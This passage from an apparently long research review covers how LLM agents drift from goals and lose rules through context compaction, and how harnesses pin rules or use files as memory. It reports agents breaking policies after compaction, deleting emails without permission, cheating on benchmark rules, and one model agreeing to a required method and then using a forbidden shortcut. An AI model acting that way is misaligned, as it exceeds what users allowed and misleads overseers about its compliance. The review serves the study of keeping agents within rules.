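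Another experiment used each model's own history. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt to demand low emissions and left everything else in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, which in one run wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". Messages after the edit also argued for profit, but the history was probably the main obstacle to switching, since all the newer models had resisted such messages in the basic test.

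The study offers less support for competing authority as a cause of drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet was among the models most easily led into drift by a bad history. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user but resisted drift better in several other tests. At least in these models, then, following the instruction hierarchy is a poor predictor of resistance to drift. A direct order at the start of a task may also affect an agent differently from the hints it encounters along the way.

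The harm a bad history does depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of how sick they were. Most models recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's mistakes, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. They ran five or ten simulations per experimental condition. They finished in February 2026, so the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

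This evidence suggests that a first violation is more worrying than a long context for the shop agent. If an earlier agent had already edited `billing/` twice and handed over its history, the new agent might treat such edits as normal. A harness could avoid passing on this pattern by starting the new agent with a clean context and an accurate list of finished files.

### Placement against wording

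*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested the same instruction in different places, which none of the experiments above did. The instruction required agents to check a set of files by opening each one individually, although they also had a tool that processed the files as a batch. Across 192 sessions, the instruction appeared in the system prompt, the user's message, or a tool's description, or was repeated.

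Compliance was lowest, at 26%, when the instruction was in the tool description and highest, at 65%, when it was repeated. Wording had a larger effect than position, accounting for 35.8% of the variation in compliance compared with 8.9%.

The most effective wording differed from model to model. In a related experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied fully with "do NOT batch read", while compliance was 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for GPT-4o. Mentioning a deadline the next day raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance to 100%, but addressing it as a senior auditor raised it to only 31%. The comparison with position may also overstate how much wording matters. Shin gives "check these files" as the plainest version of the instruction. If agents saw nothing more specific about the method, part of the effect would come from whether they received the rule at all.

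Making the batch tool unavailable worked better than moving the instructions. With the default wording, every model had ignored the required method in every session, but average compliance rose to about 75% without the batch tool. Correcting the agent during the session also worked in all 30 default-wording sessions that tested it. Asking the agent whether it would comply was much less useful. In all ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open the files individually and then used the shortcut anyway.

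These tasks were short, so the results concern placement and not drift over time, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The results are still a reason not to rely on the description of the shop agent's editing tool to convey the ban on `billing/`. Repeating the instruction is a better option, but it can have side effects. In the ledger experiment, a small model began to misreport duplicates.

### Prohibitions and requirements

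Some kinds of instruction may lose force faster than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this with an agent that investigated a website fault after reading a file of eight formatting rules at its second turn. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The user asked for a detailed report on the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. The varied timing makes this close to a fair test of drift.

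Gamage reports that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. These figures describe two rules in one model, Mistral Large 3. Its full results are more mixed:

| Replies by Mistral Large 3 that followed the rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
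| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Only the bans on bullet points and code blocks lost much force, and models would normally use both in an incident report. Results for individual rules cover only three other models. Qwen 3.5 also began to use bullet points much more often, Nemotron 120B showed no steady trend, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. For the remaining eight models, the data include only whether a reply broke any rule. Between turns 5 and 25, the share of replies that broke a rule rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4, but fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. Each percentage comes from about 30 runs, or 50 for Claude Sonnet 4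 at turn 5.

Gamage favours dilution as the explanation, but two results suggest another cause. Adding descriptions of 20 unneeded tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5 but made no difference at turn 25. Slightly longer neutral descriptions, tested in two models, caused 38% as much harm as the original descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. If length alone were responsible, the neutral text should have done as much harm as the original.

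Imitation explains the contrast between the two kinds of rule more naturally. Each reply that includes the incident number becomes an example for later replies, while a reply without bullet points leaves no obvious pattern to copy. Once a bulleted list appears, it becomes an example too. Gamage accepts that imitation may contribute but objects that it should have kept compliance with requirements near 100% from the start, which did not happen in every model. But a pattern needs time to form, and Nemotron's compliance with the three requirements rose from 37% to 57% of replies at turn 5 to 87% to 100% at turn 25. To separate the two causes, Gamage proposes testing late turns with an artificial history that contains no violations.

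Prohibitions may also have a weakness unrelated to the length of the task. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model used a word that its instructions had forbidden. In just over a quarter of them, naming the word had made the model more likely to use it. The paper suggests naming a broader category or describing what the model should do instead. The shop agent's rule could list the directories the agent may edit, which would avoid mentioning `billing/`, and each permitted edit might then reinforce the rule. Neither paper tested such a change on a long coding task.

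Formatting rules may also be a poor stand-in for serious prohibitions, such as a ban on revealing passwords. Models have a strong habit of writing bulleted lists, and an unwanted list is harmless. Gamage considers the two kinds of rule structurally identical but leaves open whether a password ban would lose force at the same rate.

### Whether drift keeps growing

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest real tasks in this literature, 57 sessions of mostly software engineering collected from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points, the researchers copied the context, told the model to set the task aside, and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. Another model scored the reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the usual reserve of an AI assistant. The researchers compared each score with the score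 for a reply given after meaningless filler of the same length.

Of 23 models tested on a session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after real session text than after filler. Across the 57 sessions, the effect was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Compaction neither reset it nor made it worse. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. Since the filler matched the real text in length, dilution by length can't explain the gap.

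The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across all sessions was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but judges from four other model families did not agree on its direction. Comparisons between models were more stable. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

Naming Python as a favourite language breaks no instruction, so a format test by Ding and colleagues is more relevant to rules. They asked for a single command with no introduction or markup, and four Anthropic models complied less often after real session text than after filler. The request came last in the context, so distance from the instruction can't explain the drop. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly.

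A reminder of about 78 tokens restored both the usual tone and the format. For other format rules, however, an exchange with the same structure that did not mention the assistant's identity worked just as well. Some reminders may therefore help by interrupting a pattern, regardless of which rule they restate.

*Drift No More?* (2025) also found that drift levels off, in artificial rewriting tasks and in simulated customer-service conversations. It measured drift with KL divergence, which indicates how far apart two probability distributions are, and with a model's ratings. Goal reminders lowered the level at which drift settled.

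A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each turn removes a share λ of the existing drift and adds a fixed amount b:

dₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)dₜ + b

Drift then settles at b/λ. With b = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, drift covers 83% of the distance to its limit of 0.25 in eight turns. If reminders raised λ to 0.5, drift would settle at 0.10. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that an eight-round experiment could show steady growth in a process that later levels off.

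| Study | What the researchers scored | Change over the task |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Compliance with a system prompt | Fell within eight rounds |
| Arike and colleagues | Investments that conflicted with the goal | Rose with a longer first phase |
| Menon and colleagues | The same, including existing holdings | Little drift in most newer models unless the history already contained it |
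| Gamage | Formatting rules | Two prohibitions lost force in one model, one of them also in another |
| Ding and colleagues | Tone of replies to unrelated questions | Appeared early and did not accumulate |
| *Drift No More?* | Statistical divergence and a model's ratings | Levelled off |

The studies' curves are easier to reconcile than their measures, which track different things. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell by 36 points between turns 5 and 13 but by only 17 over the next 12 turns, which could mean it was approaching a plateau. But a model's tone can change while it obeys every rule, and its word probabilities can change without affecting its actions, so a plateau in either is weak evidence about whether an agent will eventually edit a forbidden directory. The studies that scored compliance used short conversations, simulated trading or formatting rules, and none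 tested a serious prohibition over hundreds of steps of real work.

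## What is lost when a long history is summarized

An agent can also lose a rule altogether when the harness compacts its history. Anything the summary leaves out is gone unless it is also saved elsewhere, such as in a file.

### How compaction works

The standard method, self-summarization, adds a short routine to the agent loop:

1. After each step, the harness compares the size of the context with a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the window.
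2. Once the context reaches the threshold, the harness asks the model to summarize the work so far.
3. The harness starts a new context from the system prompt, the summary and, in some designs, the last few steps word for word.
4. The agent continues until the context reaches the threshold again.

*RECAP* (2026) describes how, at each compaction after the first, the model summarizes its current context, which consists of the previous summary and the steps taken since. A detail missing from one summary can't return in the next unless the agent comes across it again.

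With a threshold of 160,000 tokens and summaries of 5,000, the shop agent would compact its history at steps 105, 206 and 307. When the failing test gives it a reason to go into `billing/` at step 310, nearly all it has left of the first 300 steps is a 5,000-token summary produced by three rounds of summarizing.

Some loss is unavoidable because, as *KVMem* (2026) explains, two different histories can produce the same summary. Suppose the user asked the agent at step 40 to leave a configuration file alone in one history but not in the other. If the summaries are identical, the agent can't tell at step 310 whether the user made that request. A longer summary makes this less likely, but ruling it out would require knowing what later steps will need.

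### Task scores under frequent compaction

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran four models in the same harness, OpenCode, on three sets of tasks that take hours. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a command-line program from a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to do better on a given test. The compaction threshold ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Lowering it from the highest value to the lowest raised the average number of compactions per run from 2 to 15 for GPT-5.4 and from less than 1 to 5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

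Neither model's scores changed much. Both have windows of about 1 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how they perform when the window is nearly full. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reached the compaction threshold, so its results are uninformative. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above. At 160,000 tokens, it scored only 0.38 and averaged 28 compactions per run. Its ProgramBench scores changed little, and the PostTrainBench results were too noisy to interpret for any model.

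The number of compactions doesn't fully explain the drop, because GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more. Newer models may write better summaries, or training with longer context windows may have given them more practice at continuing from a summary. Salle and colleagues also argue that losing detail does less harm on such benchmarks. The goal never changes and the agent's code stays on disk, so the agent can reread most of what a summary omits.

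Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, found much the same with shorter contexts, commonly limited to 16,000–50,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of agent and long-document tasks when frequent compaction kept their contexts short. Short contexts can also save developers money. On three open models, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

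### Choosing what to discard

Salle and colleagues compared self-summarization with four variants at the 160,000-token threshold. The first replaces old tool results with a placeholder, keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent ones, and summarizes only when that isn't enough. The second saves the complete history to a file before each summary and tells the agent where to find it. The third removes older reasoning from the history before summarizing it, and the fourth has the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary.

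| Change in PaperBench score from ordinary self-summarization | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool results cleared | Little | Little | Little |
| Full history saved to disk | Little | Little | −0.14 |
| Older reasoning removed | Little | −0.16 | Little |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Little | −0.16 | −0.20 |

No variant clearly beat the ordinary method on any of the three benchmarks. The size of the losses on PaperBench is uncertain because the scores come from three papers with two runs each, but a method that is harmless for one model can evidently lower another's scores. Haiku's summaries may have suited Opus because both models come from Anthropic.

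The saved history helped no model, even though it should have made compaction lossless. This is probably because an agent won't search a huge log unless it suspects something is missing. In these tasks, the agent's own code was also a more convenient record of what it had done.

For shorter coding tasks, a harness can work without summaries. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) studied a coding agent whose tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. The paper's method, observation masking, replaces every tool result older than the last ten turns with a placeholder and keeps all of the agent's reasoning and commands. The paper compared masking with summaries and with the full history on 500 real software issues.

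| Issues solved (cost per issue) | Full history | Old results masked | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

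Masking and summarization each cut the cost by about half in most cases. Only Gemini with reasoning solved significantly fewer issues than it did with the full history, and the drop was larger with summaries than with masking. Qwen3-Coder also took 13% more turns with summaries than with masking, and Gemini without reasoning took about 15% more. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries lengthen runs because they obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

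Masking would suit the shop agent because tool results take up four fifths of its history. If each placeholder took ten tokens, its context after 500 steps would be about 170,000 tokens instead of 753,500, and a 200,000-token window would last for nearly 600 steps instead of 131. The context still grows, however, so a long enough task eventually needs a summary. Lindenbauer and colleagues masked first and summarized only as a last resort, which on 50 issues cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone. The number of results to keep also needs tuning. Keeping ten worked badly in a second harness, OpenHands, which leaves failed attempts in the history, while keeping 58 worked about as well as summarizing.

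### Losing track of the current step

Much tighter limits do harm the agent's performance, even when it can look up everything again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps, with contexts of at most 16,000 tokens. At limits from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarizing it, or slightly better. Summarizing worked better only at the tightest limit, where the agent completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% without. Tight limits also made the agent more likely to solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

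To see how summaries had harmed the agent, Min and colleagues took finished runs and resampled the last decision using different versions of the history. At a limit of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it read a summary, 66.6% when it read the full history, and 77.2% when it read only the most recent text. With a summary, it often kept working after the task was done. In other tests, agents made more invalid calls and repeated more earlier calls just after a compaction. A list of facts and plans seems to show the agent's progress less clearly than the raw sequence of actions does.

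The wording of the summary prompt makes a large difference here. A model rewrote the prompt using pairs of summaries, one of which had led to fewer blocked or repeated actions than the other. The new prompt was then tested on new tasks with a limit of about 4,000 tokens.

| AppWorld tasks completed | Full history | Existing summary prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
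| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 46.1% | 84.5% |

The existing prompt comes from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. The rewritten prompt eliminated the loss for Kimi, although the researchers developed it with MiniMax.

### Rules that summaries leave out

An agent can lose rules without its task score changing. ProgramBench forbids the agent to copy the original program, use the internet, or derive its version from the original. These rules appear only in the user's first message, so after a compaction they stay in the context only if the summary restates them. Salle and colleagues had a judge model check each summary for the three rules, and its verdicts agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 110.

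On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The summary prompt had explicitly asked for any constraints "that should persist". Models differed greatly:

| | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

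Some of the rise in the share of rules lost between the first summary and the tenth probably comes from a change in the mix of runs, since Opus kept most of the rules but seldom compacted ten times. Even so, the loss slows down. If every summary kept each remaining rule with the same 69% chance as the first, fewer than 3% would be left after ten, but 36% were. This is partly because some models keep rules much more reliably than others. A rule may also be easier to notice in a short summary than in the original history, making it more likely to be kept in the next one.

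Salle and colleagues found a similar bias in 44 real coding sessions. People had given 269 instructions that still applied when the harness compacted the history, and the resulting summaries kept 81% of them. The summaries dropped only 6.2% of requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of exclusions, such as a request not to touch certain files. With a second judge model, the measured overall loss was higher, at 24.5%, but the pattern was much the same. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it must avoid. The code also shows which features are half-built, but not which files were off limits.

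### Why estimates of survival differ

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower average survival rate of 17%. Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues tested only side constraints, which govern how an agent does a task, while more than a third of the instructions in the real sessions were feature requirements. For exclusions and process instructions alone, the survival rate in those sessions was about 64%.

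The material was also harder. Wang and colleagues usually placed a constraint once, at the top of about 100,000 tokens of other text. In one of their three settings, this text was about 128 separate chats joined together, and the compactors other than GPT-5.4-mini kept an average of only 1.1% of constraints. A summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first chat as no longer applying to the last.

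The use of artificial histories doesn't fully explain these losses. When the histories came from coding agents that had worked on real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints taken from those issues. Most of the summaries came from open models such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are much weaker than the models used in the real coding sessions, and this difference probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Results also depended on the prompt. In two of the three settings, a prompt from the open-source agent Pi kept 14.5 percentage points more of the constraints than one from Anthropic.

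Constraints survived better when they were near the end of the history, close to the request for a summary. This differs from the U-shape in question answering, where the beginning also has an advantage. Constraints also survived better in shorter histories, and the best compactors kept around 90% of them in 10,000 tokens of agent history. Compacting early therefore seems to help, but it also means compacting more often, and a constraint has to survive every summary. Labelling a constraint as important also helped, raising survival from 9.1% to 22.0% in one comparison.

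### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

A missing rule does harm only if the agent later has a chance to break it. Salle and colleagues state that cheating in ProgramBench began before the first compaction, which would mean that lost rules did not cause it. Their breakdown by model supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of its 12 runs with violations, Opus broke a rule before any compaction, typically within the first 30 steps. The same was true of only 1 of 11 such runs for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These two models mostly broke a rule after a summary had dropped it, but their summaries dropped most rules, so the timing is weak evidence that losing the rule caused the violation.

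In runs with no violations before the first compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary dropped and 0.3% of those it kept between that compaction and the next. In the real coding sessions, they violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again and 26 of 137 preserved ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Agents violated none of the six dropped exclusions that became relevant.

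*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a policy after compaction. An agent first read a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then did some harmless work, and finally received a request that the policy forbade. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, never broke a policy while the full history was in the context. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 but zero for GLM-5.1. Agents that had never seen a policy took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction removed much of the policies' effect but not all of it.

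Chen also tested whether the missing policy caused the violations. GLM-5.1 violated the policy in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the policy, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary. In another test, one model wrote the summary and another continued from it.

| Runs with a violation | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
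| Summary by GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Summary by Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The average violation rate varied by about 51 percentage points depending on the summarizer and by about 26 depending on the agent. Individual figures are rough because each cell had only 15 runs, but much of GLM's good record clearly came from its summaries.

The loss mostly affected arbitrary company policies. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 for norms that models tend to respect without being told, such as not revealing private data. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of policies that survived from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

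These tests exaggerate the everyday risk, because the summaries were unusually short and a forbidden request always followed, but they show what can happen when such a request does come. Wang and colleagues found the same in an inbox experiment with gpt-oss-120b, based on a reported accident. The user asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user told it only to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions: 28 of the 75 in which the summary had dropped the constraint, and 2 of the 25 in which the summary had kept it.

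When the user repeated the constraint right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. Restoring a rule may not be enough if the rest of the summary contradicts it.

### Pinning rules

The simplest protection is to pin rules, which means that the harness stores them separately from the history being summarized and puts them back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's main test, pinning reduced violations from 30% to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It also worked when the relevant rule was pinned among 15 others. Pinning did not make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with pinning and 90% with the policy in an uncompacted history.

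Many harnesses in effect already pin the system prompt, so it matters where an instruction is placed. In another of Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the policy was in the system message. It raised violations by 50 points when the same policy came from the user, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool result. The ban on `billing/` is in the shop agent's system prompt and would probably remain after every compaction. If the user had added it in a message at step 50, three summaries would have had to preserve it by step 310. Keeping the oldest turn of the history word for word also prevented violations in Chen's tests, but only because that turn contained the policy.

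A harness can pin a rule only after someone or something has recognized it. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and copy any constraints to a list, which the harness then added after the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. In a two-choice test of whether a model would follow the constraints, it chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% of the time with the list added. Because the small model reads only user messages, it would miss a rule in a project's documentation. Pinning also only keeps a rule visible, so an agent can still drift from it as the history grows.

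### When to compact

Summarizing at a fixed threshold can interrupt an agent in the middle of a calculation or a search. In one mathematics test with a small Qwen model, fixed-interval summaries turned wrong answers into right ones 1,486 times and right answers into wrong ones 1,009 times. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the model choose when to summarize. At regular intervals, the harness prompts the model to summarize or continue, based on a short list of conditions such as having just settled part of the problem. If the model continues, the harness removes the prompt from the context.

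| Average accuracy on three search tests | No compaction | Last three turns kept | Summary at a fixed threshold | Summary when the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% | 41.2% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% | 59.6% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 59.2% |

Keeping only the last three turns worked about as well as summarizing at a fixed threshold, much as masking did for coding agents. The advantage of letting the model choose when to compact depended on the list of conditions. Without the list, GLM's accuracy fell to 41.0%, no better than with the fixed threshold. The models usually chose to compact well before the context reached that threshold, so part of the gain may come from compacting earlier rather than at better moments.

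### Training models to summarize

Developers can also train a model to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL* (2026), Li, Hou and colleagues first had three different models write summaries for the same coding agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, which solved 49.0%, 50.5% or 55.5% of software issues depending on the summarizer. They then trained models on tasks that included compaction, rewarding both the actions and the summaries according to whether the final solution was correct.

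| | Software issues solved | Command-line tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air with compaction, before training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained to act after compaction, but not to summarize | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained to do both | 66.4% | 26.2% |

On the software issues, most of the gain came from learning to work from a summary, while on the command-line tasks nearly all of it came from learning to write one. Training also made the summaries longer and more detailed. Z.ai has since used the method to train its GLM-5.2 model.

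*RECAP* points out that a reward for the final result is only an indirect signal about any single summary, since much happens between the two. For rules, the signal can be missing. If the tests don't check whether the agent stayed out of `billing/`, a summary that drops the ban earns the same reward as one that keeps it, or a higher one if breaking the ban makes the tests pass. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) supervises summaries more directly by checking whether each entry comes from a tool result or an earlier accepted summary, and removing unsupported reasoning. This can keep a false conclusion from entering the agent's record, but it can't restore a rule the summary omitted.

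## Files as memory outside the context window

A file can keep a rule or a test result word for word through any number of compactions, and it takes up no space in the context until the agent opens it. It helps only if the agent writes down the right things and reads them again when they matter. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, saving the full history to disk did not by itself help any model.

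### From MemGPT to ordinary files

In 2023, Charles Packer and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a language model could manage its memory the way an operating system does. An operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast working memory and its large, slow disk as programs need it. In their system, MemGPT, the context window corresponds to the working memory and an external store to the disk, according to the reading list *Research Papers & Technical White Papers on Agent Memory*. The model itself decides what to move between the two.

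Many later products stored the model's memory in a specialized database. The database typically holds short passages, each with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Given a query, it returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. *From Agent Memory to Agent Filesystem* (2026) describes how developers have since moved toward plain files. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic released a memory tool that lets the model view, create, edit and delete text files in a directory.

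One advantage of files is that a coding agent can already use them. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) points out that the same few operations (list, read, write, search and execute) work on almost any material, including instructions. A developer can describe a workflow in a text file for the agent to read when needed, instead of programming a new tool.

### The life of a note

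Suppose the shop agent discovers at step 150 that the checkout tests fail unless it first starts a local payment simulator. The agent needs this fact again at step 310, after two more compactions. A note will help only if six things go right.

The agent first has to decide to write the note, and small models rarely do so unprompted. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave one model six dedicated memory tools, but it tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses during training. An agent can also write down the wrong things. The memory file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) contains an instruction to store only durable information and a warning that the agent's current position will be out of date by the time it reads the file again.

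Next, the agent has to name the file. A descriptive name such as `checkout-tests-need-simulator.md` lets the agent see what the file is about without opening it, unlike `notes7.md`. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents made 3 to 6 search turns per run when files had plain names in a single directory, and 7 to 16 when they had random identifiers in nested directories. Both the names and the nesting contributed to the difference.

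At step 310, the agent has to recall that the note exists. If the latest summary doesn't mention it, the agent has little reason to look. The harness can help by showing the agent a list of its notes. In *Is this machine playing?*, the system prompt after each reset contains the agent's general knowledge in full, but only a one-line summary of each past episode. Such a list takes up tokens at every step, so it has to stay short.

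An agent has to find a note before it can use it. In the traces that *System Optimizations* examined, searching for files took about 43% of the agents' turns and 28% of the cost. The agents didn't remember the directory layout between sessions, so 42% of their directory listings repeated one from another session. A search can also miss the right note. *SAGE* (2026) traced 39 errors on questions about updated facts, and in 36 of them the system had stored the right memory but its search left it out of the ten results the model saw. In one case, a man's health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the search returned an older state and the model answered "Highly Positive". That system stored memories in a graph, but any search that returns a limited number of results can fail in this way.

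An agent can also read the right note and not use it. In another *SAGE* case, the second search result showed that a monthly income had risen from $7,000 to $8,000, and the model still answered that the income was unknown.

Finally, the agent has to judge whether the note is still true. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models a stored constraint whose source had since been withdrawn. When the models could check only a few sources, they often relied on the constraint without checking it. For the shop agent, a note that `billing/` is off limits might remain after the ban is lifted, and the agent would then leave some work unfinished. A note permitting edits to `billing/` would do more damage if the owners had since withdrawn their permission.

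If each of the six steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the note would work about 74% of the time. A harness can raise that figure by performing some of the steps for the model.

### Progress files and notes across windows

Anthropic took this approach in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), which compares an agent on a long project to engineers who work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. An initializer agent runs once and sets up the project. After that, a coding agent starts each session with an empty context, adds to the work and leaves a record for the next session.

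The record consists of a few files with fixed roles. In Anthropic's setup, a new session uses a progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, and the code's version history to see where the work stands. A feature list describes what the finished program should do and marks which features pass their tests, and a script starts the development environment. According to a write-up of an AI Engineer conference talk (2026), the team kept the feature list in JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

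The feature list can have over 200 entries. According to Seven Mental's summary, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the design addresses two failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, or they saw some finished work and declared the whole project done. A list of unfinished features makes both mistakes less likely. Fixed file names also remove most of the trouble with naming, recalling and finding files, since every session begins by reading the same ones. The agent can still make inaccurate entries, so the shop agent, for instance, should mark a file as converted only after a search finds no more calls to the old library.

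This evidence comes from Anthropic's own engineering experience, not a controlled comparison, and some of it is already out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic made the harness start fresh contexts. *Scaling Managed Agents* cites the need for these resets as an assumption that became outdated with Claude Opus 4.5. A later Anthropic harness, which divides the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator, still carries context between sessions in structured files.

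OpenAI offers a looser design for GPT-6 Astra in its coding agent, Codex. The model can keep notes across context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it left out of its notes. At launch the feature was experimental, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

Notes preserve what the agent expected to need, and search can recover information it left out. But search, like the saved histories, only helps if the agent suspects that something is missing. OpenAI's announcement gives no score for the feature, so it's unclear how often Astra searches when it should.

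### Clearing the context and keeping only files

Luo and colleagues tested how well agents can learn to depend on files. In their September 2026 paper, the agent works in four environments with an ordinary command line and a directory that lasts for the whole task. Before the harness clears the context as it approaches its limit, the agent must write a short continuation file and can write any other files.

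In Shop, the agent makes a series of purchases over six sessions, and later purchases depend on earlier ones. In Coding, it repairs software; in DeepResearch, it searches a fixed collection of documents; and in AutoResearch, it builds and improves machine-learning models. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on all four. They rewarded only success on the task, so the model had to learn for itself what to write down.

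They compared the result with several alternatives. Mem0 is a separate store of extracted facts, and Letta Code is a coding agent whose file store descends from MemGPT. Two other versions of the model had the same amount of training. One kept its memory in summaries, using the CompactionRL method, and the other had the six memory tools. Each figure covers 128 test tasks.

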